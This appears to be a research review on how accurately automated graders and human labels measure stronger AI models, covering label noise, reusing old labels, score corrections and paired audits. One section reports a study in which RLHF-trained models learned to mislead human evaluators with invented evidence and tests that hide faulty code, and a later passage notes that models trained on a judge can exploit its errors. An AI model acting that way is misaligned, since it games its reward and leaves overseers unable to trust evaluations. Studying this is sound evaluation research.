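When a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so a valid proof passes even if its approach is unfamiliar. But the program only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks with 4,833 findings. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

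### Unfamiliar style or difficult problems?

The studies that rewrite answers provide the clearest evidence that an answer's form alone can cause grading errors. When a checker accepts one version of an answer and rejects a mathematically identical one, the problem's difficulty cannot be the reason. The rephrasing experiment with the process reward model is similar, though it involved a model trained against that grader. These experiments do not show whether newer models use unfamiliar forms more often.

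Problem difficulty also matters, at least for judges without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi put the false rejection rate in Zhou and colleagues' experiments at 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The comparison does not control for solution style, and harder problems may need longer or more unusual solutions.

None of these studies separates the two causes for successive models. Huang and colleagues come closest for answer checkers, but they have not tested their explanation, that harder problems are responsible, on problems that both weak and strong models solved. Gupta and Joshi still consider it a hypothesis that graders with an answer key become less accurate as the graded model changes. For proofs, such a comparison would also require experts to record which correct solutions took an unusual route. Researchers could then measure whether a judge rejects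 those more often than conventional solutions to the same problems.

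## Are the human labels themselves less reliable on stronger outputs?

Asking experts to grade unusual proofs helps only if the experts grade them correctly. Almost all studies of automated grader accuracy also rely on correct reference labels, because they count every disagreement with a label as the grader's mistake. If human labelers make more mistakes on a newer model's outputs, an automated grader may seem to get worse when it hasn't, or seem reliable when it has got worse.

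### What bad labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose a grader is right about 90% of an old model's outputs, the human labels are right about 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The table compares this with two things that could happen when a new model arrives. In the "noisier labels" column, people find the new model's outputs harder to judge and label only 80% of them correctly, while the grader is as accurate as before. In the "shared errors" column, 20% of the new outputs are wrong in a way that both people and the grader miss, and the old error rates apply to the rest.

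| | Old outputs | New outputs, noisier labels | New outputs, shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels that are right | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Grader verdicts that are right | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Agreement between grader and labels | 86% | 74% | 89% |
| Agreement between two human raters | 91% | 68% | 92% |

Noisier labels lower measured agreement by 12 points, although the grader is unchanged. When the human labelers and the grader make the same errors, measured agreement rises by 3 points even though the grader's true accuracy has fallen by 18. A second human labeler would reveal the noise but would make the shared errors look even more trustworthy.

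In *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have been too quick to validate LLM judges by their correlation with human ratings of doubtful validity. They also cite evidence that very uncertain human labels can inflate this correlation, so noisy labels don't always make a grader look worse.

### Crowd workers and professionals

Translation provides the clearest case of human labels changing how accurate graders appear. Freitag and colleagues compared the professional translators' error counts with WMT's own ratings of the same systems and found that they disagreed badly. For English–German, WMT's raters ranked the heavily paraphrased human translation last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine.

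WMT's human ratings and the professionals' ratings also disagree on the machine translations. Kendall's tau between them, calculated from the published rankings, is 0.33 for the seven English–German systems and 0.29 for the eight Chinese–English ones. The average automatic metric agreed more closely with the professionals, with taus of 0.64 and 0.44 respectively. Almost all the individual metrics also agreed with the professionals more closely than WMT's human ratings did.

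The same metrics looked less accurate when judged by the WMT ratings, so part of their apparent inaccuracy came from the labels.

WMT's crowd workers and simple metrics such as BLEU may also have made the same errors. For Chinese–English, these metrics looked better than average under the WMT ratings (0.51 against 0.31) but worse than average under the professionals' ratings (0.34 against 0.44). The crowd workers had judged each translation by comparing it with a human-written one, as BLEU does, so both may have penalized good translations that used different words. With only eight systems, this pattern could be chance.

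Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and another group of professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For English–German, the crowd workers' average ratings for the ten translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals' simple ratings put the systems in almost the same order as the detailed error counts did, so the raters' expertise seems to have mattered more than the rating method.

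Freitag and colleagues suggest that cheap ratings are good enough when translations are poor but become less useful as quality improves. That is plausible, but they mostly studied top systems, so they did not show that the same raters were more accurate on the output of weak ones.

### When wrong labels penalize the best models

Label errors can distort comparisons even if they are no more common than before. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a system picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They scored the same predictions against the original answer key, a 2022 re-annotation, and a further correction by three lexicographers. ConSeC and SANDWiCH are specialized systems for this task.

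| System | Original key | 2022 key | Lexicographers' key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH beats GPT-5.5 on the original answer key but trails it by 10 points on the corrected one. A model that is usually right is marked wrong on most mislabelled questions, whereas a weaker model would have got some of them wrong anyway. SANDWiCH lost points on the corrected key, perhaps because it had learned from training data with similar mistakes.

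The lexicographers reviewed only 363 questions on which a panel based on GPT-5.5 had disputed the 2022 key. This selection could exaggerate GPT-5.5's gain. But leading models from families outside the panel also gained about 3 points at that step. Most of GPT-5.5's improvement also came from the 2022 key, which is older than the model.

### People misled by a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model, may also lead people to make more mistakes by making the model's wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at evaluating the model.

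The study used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run the program and write their own tests. The reference labels came from readers without a time limit for the first task and from an average of 34 tests per program for the second.

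The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
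| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 points after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain their rise. People also put in no less effort after training. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model than on the untrained one.

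The evaluators' comments suggest how the models misled them. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's faulty programs could pass all the tests the evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one.

This result is close to the case in the "shared errors" column, because the automated reward and human approval both rose without a matching improvement in correctness. A developer who checked the reward against human ratings made in three minutes would have seen little wrong.

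Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise strong objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They report that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward models never saw the passages. The question-answering model could therefore only learn to sound right. When they retrained with the general reward, full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human study.

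The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it.

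The criticism casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, but the study still shows that people can accept far more of one model's errors than another's when the two are about equally accurate. The trained models were not much stronger, though, so the study supports a concern about training against human approval rather than about model strength. Its evaluators also worked quickly, and experts with more time might have done better.

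### Do experts agree about recent models' outputs?

Medicine has some of the best data on expert agreement. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that doctors gave to answers by clinicians and nine AI models. It compared how often doctors agreed with each other to how often three leading LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) agreed with the doctors.

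| Task | Two doctors | Best of the three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% |
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% |
| Emergency-room cases | 88% | 91% |
| *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% |
| Patient management cases | 95% | 84% |

Agreement of 84% is well below how often doctors agreed with each other on the management cases, but 68% matches their agreement on the diagnostic cases, which used a 19-point scoring scheme. Comparing a grader's agreement on old and new outputs therefore requires knowing how well people agreed on each. The figures don't show whether doctors agree less about the outputs of stronger models.

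*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides some evidence that human labels may be no less reliable on stronger outputs. Its data contain 60,896 verdicts on whether AI responses to health questions met particular criteria, and the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most about borderline responses and less about clearly good or clearly bad ones. If a new model gives clearly good answers more often, doctors should agree more often about its answers.

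This result partly follows from how the researchers measured quality. They used the share of doctors who approved a response, and doctors can't disagree much about a response that nearly all of them approve. The relationship was much weaker, though still present, with a version of the measure designed to reduce this overlap between quality and agreement. Agreement also doesn't prove that the doctors were right, since they could all have missed the same subtle error.

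Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Some of the noise in the labels therefore comes from the questions themselves and could be fixed before anyone grades a new model.

In mathematics, expert graders face errors that are easy to miss. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, reports that models often make a single unjustified assumption that greatly simplifies the problem, and confidently state it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, which could persuade a reader that it is valid. Graders also met correct approaches that were new to them. These observations come from reading the proofs and don't measure how often the graders were wrong.

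### Finding out who is right

Researchers sometimes use a stronger model to settle disagreements between a grader and a person. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. GPT-5.5 agreed with the LLM judges on 18 of them, including 10 of the 25 that the judges had passed and the person had failed. This suggests the people were sometimes wrong, but GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and many of the disputes were about how much a gap in a proof should matter.

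Running a program gives better evidence because persuasive writing can't influence the result. It also takes little effort once the tests exist. But it works only for some tasks, and the tests can be faulty. They must also differ from any the developer used in training, or the model may have learned to pass them without solving the problem, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did.

Experts can grade almost any output, but they are expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimate that closely reproducing their ranking of translation systems (an expected tau of 0.9) would take 951 professional ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) had doctors' labels for only 50 cases, enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

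Adjudication reduces the work of labeling by concentrating on difficult cases. Two experts independently graded more than 40% of the proofs in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) and discussed any marks that differed by more than one point out of seven. In Philippov and colleagues' study, three lexicographers made over 1,000 separate decisions to correct 211 labels, and still discarded 56 questions because they couldn't agree or found no usable answer.

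Experts also need to work independently of the grader. In the proof-grading study, they could consult an AI-generated verdict before giving a mark, which risks copying the AI's errors into the reference labels. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their graders summaries written by o4-mini. To check for this problem, they compared the graders' agreement with o4-mini before and after introducing the summaries.

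Reviewing only disputed cases misses any error that fools both the grader and the person. Experts also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree. In the "shared errors" column of the first table, a careful recheck of 50 such cases would find about 11 mistakes, compared with probably none for the old model.

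## Can human labels collected on older models be reused for a new one?

Human labels on an old model's outputs show how often a judge accepts wrong outputs and rejects correct ones. A developer could use these error rates to correct the judge's score for a new model, without paying anyone to grade the new model's outputs. But this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, and judges often accept a larger share of a stronger model's errors.

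### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a share *x* of a model's outputs is correct, the judge's average pass rate is y = a + Jx, where *a* is the false acceptance rate. Solving for x gives

x = (y − a) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 78% of outputs, the corrected score is (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 80%.

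Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for LLM judges because it still works if the share of correct outputs changes, for example from 60% for the old model to 80% for the new one. It assumes that correctness is the only difference between the models' outputs that affects the judge's verdict.

Prediction-powered inference can't reuse old labels in this way. It adjusts the judge's average by the average gap between labels and verdicts, and that gap changes with the model's accuracy even when the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.84 on every model. It gives a model that is right 60% of the time a score of 63.4%, which is 3.4 points too high. It gives a model that is right 80% of the time a score of 79.2%, and subtracting the old 3.4 points would lower this to 75.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives exactly 80%.

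Lee and colleagues demonstrated this advantage in a simulation where they fixed the judge's error rates in advance. They also tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, and it worked well. But they split the labelled comparisons at random into calibration and test sets, so this test doesn't show what happens when the labels come from an older model.

The correction also makes the score less precise. With unlimited verdicts, its variance is approximately

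[(1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the calibration set. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, 100 labelled outputs of each kind, and a model that is right half of the time. The corrected score has a 95% interval of about ±9 points. If people instead labelled 200 of the new model's outputs and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be ±7. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone in this comparison, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for it. So the main attraction of the correction is that the labels already exist.

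### What happens when the error rates have changed

In the invented example with blatant and subtle errors, the judge's sensitivity was 0.95 on both models, but its specificity was 0.84 on the old model and 0.51 on the new one. Suppose the old model is right 60% of the time and the new one 80%.

| | Old model | New model | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 points |
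| Judge's score | 63.4% | 85.8% | 22.4 points |
| Score corrected with the old model's error rates | 60.0% | 88.4% | 28.4 points |

The correction is exactly right for the old model but makes the new model's score less accurate. The error in the estimated gain grows from 2.4 to 8.4 points.

Li's second proposition explains why. If δ is again the differential component (the points that come from the change in the judge's error rates), the new version's pass rate is

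y_new = a_old + J_old × x_new + δ

Subtracting a_old and dividing by J_old, as the correction does, gives

corrected score = x_new + δ / J_old

In the example, false acceptance rises by 0.33 and 20% of the new model's outputs are wrong, so δ is 6.6 points. Without the correction, attenuation takes 4.2 points off the measured gain, which offsets part of δ and leaves an error of 2.4 points. The correction removes the attenuation but also divides δ by 0.79, so the error rises to 8.4 points.

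Whether the correction helps therefore depends on which way the judge's errors have changed. Suppose the new model is better. If the judge has become harsher, δ and attenuation both shrink the measured gain, so removing the attenuation helps, provided the judge still ranks the two models correctly. If the judge has become more lenient, δ and attenuation partly cancel, and the correction removes the attenuation that was offsetting δ. With an old J of 0.79 and a true gain of 20 points, the correction then improves the estimate only if δ is below about 1.9 points. Unfortunately, Li found leniency towards the stronger model with coding agents, and Zhou and colleagues found it with answers to mathematics and knowledge questions.

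### A gain that looks like a loss

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested reuse on real models, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the old, labeled model and Gemma 3 12B as the new one. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and the answer key supplied the reference labels. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used them to correct both models' scores on the rest.

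The table shows results for one judge, Mistral Large. The last column comes from PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts how much weight the judge gets. PPI++ used the same total number of labels but divided them between the two models.

| Subject | J on Qwen | J on Gemma | True gain | Judge's scores | Corrected with Qwen's labels | Labels from both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
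| Mathematics | 0.516 | 0.397 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.382 | 0.094 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.184 | 0.142 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.446 | 0.342 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected scores showed it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A developer relying on those scores would have rejected the more accurate model.

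When both models share the same error rates, *a* cancels out and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, here −12.7 / 0.382, or about −33. As long as J is positive, the correction can enlarge a difference but can't change its direction, so if the judge puts two models in the wrong order, correcting with shared labels makes the error larger. Fiedler also tested a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and with both judges the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one in all four subjects.

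Conditions for sharing labels were better in mathematics, where J was moderate for both models and the difference between the two values could have been chance. The models were almost equally accurate, but the corrected interval ran from −15.6 to −3.0, which wrongly showed Gemma to be worse. The second judge's J values were even closer, at 0.642 and 0.671, but its interval was also entirely below zero. Fiedler concludes that similar J values are necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels safely.

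Labels from both models gave more sensible but imperfect results. In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gain, and the true value fell just outside its interval (5.9 to 23.7).

These results don't show that judges get worse as models get stronger, because Fiedler chose the two models for their similar performance, and they come from different families. In biology, J fell mostly because sensitivity fell, from 98.8% on Qwen's answers to 74.6% on Gemma's, whereas stronger models usually lower specificity. The definition of success may partly explain the drop. The judge assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key covers only the chosen option, so rejecting a correct answer for thin reasoning could count as a false rejection.

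### Old labels on successive agents

Li tested label reuse on the 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents. For each pair, Li estimated the judge's error rates from the old version's patches and used those rates to correct the new version's score. The table shows how far off the measured difference between versions was on average.

| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected with the old version's labels |
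| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (incomplete sample) | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |

Across the first three judges, the correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of the comparisons, it gave a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with the nearest possible value. This happened mainly because these judges are poor at telling good patches from bad ones. Their median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied the differential component by three to five.

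The correction also multiplied sampling noise, since the pass rates and the estimated error rates both come from a limited number of patches. To measure this effect, Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent. The corrected error was on average 1.71 times the uncorrected one for simulated judges that made more errors on some issues than others, and 1.47 times for those with the same error rates on every issue. The real judges' ratio was 5.20, higher than in any of the 200 simulations of either kind. Taking the first kind as the benchmark, noise and differences in the tasks that agents fail would explain a 71% increase, out of the 420% observed. This split is rough because the simulated judges' uncorrected errors were not the same as the real ones.

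Claude Opus 5.5's error rose much less, but the four judges' average error still quadrupled on the patches that all of them had graded. The harm from reusing labels evidently depends heavily on the judge.

The harm was smaller on AgentRewardBench, where the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points and the correction made 58% of comparisons worse. Simulated judges with constant error rates for each task did slightly better with the correction than without it, so noise can't explain the rise in error. In τ-bench, using one agent's labels to correct the other's score made all 16 comparisons worse. After correction, the error averaged 28 points on airline tasks and 46 on retail tasks.

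### Evidence in favour of reuse

Labels from several older models may be safer to use for correction than labels from one, because they show how much the judge's error rates vary between models. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. The judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback, which suggests a J of about 0.2.

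The researchers then fitted a regression that models each judge's sensitivity and specificity. They calibrated it on human labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, and its maximum error was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of the judges. A simpler rule, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it, had a maximum error of 2.8%.

This is the most encouraging result for reuse, but it is based on few models. People had labelled feedback from only six of the 14 models, so calibrating on five leaves one labelled model to test on. Even if the 1.2% refers entirely to models outside the calibration set, it comes from at most six such tests. Labelling the feedback from five models also took about 200 hours. AICET studied a single group of state-of-the-art models, so its result doesn't show whether the calibration would hold for the next generation.

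A developer could also assume only that error rates are the same for outputs with similar features, rather than for all outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes ANCHOR, which, according to Li, uses observed features to carry a judge's calibration over to new models.

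This should work well if the judge's errors depend on something visible, such as length. It can't directly solve the problem of blatant and subtle errors, because detecting a subtle error already requires a reference label. It also needs old outputs that resemble the new ones. If no old response was longer than 500 words, the labels can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate on 2,000-word responses.

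Li cites mixed evidence from other studies of agents. Bodhwani and colleagues found that recalibrating a judge did not transfer on τ²-bench. Huang found that calibrating weak graders on some web agents improved their probability estimates even for an agent left out of the calibration. The two findings are compatible because probability estimates can become more accurate on average but remain too inaccurate to distinguish two similar agents.

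### Choosing a new judge

Old labels are more clearly useful when the judge changes and the graded model stays the same. Fiedler points out that a developer can run the new judge on the existing labelled outputs and estimate its error rates without new human work. If the new judge does badly, the developer can reject it immediately.

A good result is weaker evidence, because it describes the new judge's accuracy only on the old model's outputs. It may also understate the benefit of switching. Suppose the replacement in the running example catches 70% of subtle errors instead of 40%, and still catches 95% of blatant ones. Its specificity is then 0.90 on the old model's outputs, 6 points higher than the old judge's, and 0.75 on the new model's outputs, 24 points higher. The developer could make the comparison more relevant by sorting the old errors by type and testing both judges on the subtle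 ones, although the new model might also make kinds of errors that the old one never made.

### What a frozen labelled set can detect

Many teams keep a fixed set of labelled outputs, which Li calls *anchors*, and regularly run the judge on them. If agreement with the labels falls, something about the judge has changed.

The result of this check depends only on the judge and the anchors, so it stays the same when a new model is graded. In the running example, the judge's specificity on the old model's outputs is 0.84 both before and after the new model's release, even though its specificity on the new model's outputs is 0.51. Adding more old outputs would make the 0.84 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.51.

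In Li's follow-up study, three judges regraded 100 of the original patches a few days later, and each gave the same verdict on between 86% and 91% of them. The changes could come from randomness in the judges or from updates by the companies that run them. Either way, they are a reason to keep anchors, which can detect such changes. But regrading the same patches doesn't show how the judges would treat patches from an agent outside the set.

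### Labelling some of the new outputs

Labels on the new model's outputs avoid the problem, because they measure the judge's errors where the developer needs to know them. PPI++ uses them as follows:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

If λ is 0, the developer ignores the judge, and if λ is 1, the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate. Fiedler shows that this λ is approximately x(1 − x)J / [y(1 − y)].

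The same formula shows why old labels are much riskier. Suppose the labels come from an old model but the judge's average on all outputs comes from the new one. If the judge's error rates are constant, its averages on the two models differ by J times the true difference in accuracy, so λ has to be 1/J to recover that difference. Fiedler shows that this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false acceptance rate of 0.6, so that J is 0.2, and a model that is right half of the time. The best λ with fresh labels is about 0.24, which gives this poor judge little influence, but old labels require a λ of 5, which multiplies the difference between the judge's averages by 5.

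To compare two versions, Li recommends a *paired audit*. The developer draws tasks at random, obtains reference labels for both versions' outputs on those tasks, and uses the judge's verdicts on all the tasks to make the estimate more precise. Li simulated these audits on the SWE-bench version pairs, with 80 tasks in each audit.

| Method | Average width of the 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| Labels only | 14.9 points |
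| Labels and judge, λ = 1 | 19.8 points |
| Labels and judge, PPI++ | 14.2 points |

Using the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, and widened it when λ was not tuned. On AgentRewardBench, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%. On SWE-bench, labelling more of the tasks on which the judge's two verdicts differed did not help, and the interval was 15.0 points wide.

These savings are even smaller than the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for a judge no better than the graded model. One reason is that successive versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where their outcomes differ. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, and both have similar variances, Li shows that

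gain for the comparison = gain for a single score × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e)

Here "gain" is the proportional increase in the effective number of labels, *r* is the correlation between the two versions' true outcomes across tasks, and *r_e* is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two versions. The median *r* on SWE-bench was 0.615. If the judge's errors were unrelated (*r_e* = 0), the gain for the comparison would be about 39% of the gain for a single score, but the observed figure was 47%.

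Grading both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of labels needed far more than using the judge does. Under the same assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1 − r times what it would be with a separate random sample of tasks for each version, so with r at 0.615, the developer needs about 60% fewer labels. If people have already graded the old version on a random sample of the tasks, the developer can reuse those labels and collect new ones only for the new version on the same tasks. The reused labels are evidence about the old version's accuracy, not about how the judge grades the new one. Reusing them works only if people apply the same standard both times and the developer hasn't tuned the new version on those tasks.

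Even a paired audit can require hundreds of labeled tasks. Li calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement takes 778 tasks without a judge, or 613 with a judge as informative as the median one on AgentRewardBench. These figures assume that the versions' outcomes differ on a quarter of tasks and that the conclusion must hold for future tasks, not only those in the benchmark. An audit of 80 tasks can reveal a large change, but its interval of about ±7 points is too wide for most of the upgrades Li studied. With 20 tasks, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference only 89.5% of the time.

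Checking whether the old error rates still apply to a new model can take many new labels, because specificity is measured only on wrong outputs and strong models produce few of them. If the new model is right 80% of the time, 100 random labels will include about 20 wrong outputs, and an observed specificity of 0.51 would have an interval of roughly ±0.22. Fiedler's mathematics test had about 430 labelled questions for each model, and the interval for the difference in J still ran from −0.25 to +0.02. A developer with that many labels on the new model can use them to estimate its accuracy directly and has little reason to reuse the old ones.

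### How far the medical comparison holds

The problem with old labels resembles spectrum bias, in which a test's accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Doctors who estimate how common a disease is with the Rogan–Gladen correction also need sensitivity and specificity measured on people like those they are testing. Pathologists' sensitivity to stomach infections was 96% in Portugal but 66% in Mozambique. Using the Portuguese figure to correct a survey in Mozambique would underestimate infections, for the same reason that old labels overrate a new model.

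Some changes in a judge's accuracy are not spectrum effects. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol rejected many of Claude's successful conversations because of a procedural rule, and sorting labels by the severity of the error would not have corrected for this.

Developers also sometimes optimize models against the same graders that will score them. A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors, so labels collected before that training are likely to mislead in a predictable direction. Medical researchers studying a new clinic have no reason to expect this problem, because a patient's illness doesn't usually change when a clinic adopts a particular test. Even without such training, new models tend to be stronger than the labelled ones, so a developer is usually extrapolating beyond the calibration set.

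In other ways, developers have an easier task than doctors. They can give two models exactly the same questions, which makes paired audits efficient, whereas two groups of patients always differ in many ways. They can also replace a weak grader and run the new one on every stored output within hours. Medical researchers can do this only if they have kept suitable samples, as Elie and Coste did when pathologists reread the cervical smears. Replacing the grader makes old and new scores comparable in that the same grader produced them all, but it can still be more lenient towards one model than another. Developers need labels on both models' outputs to check for this.
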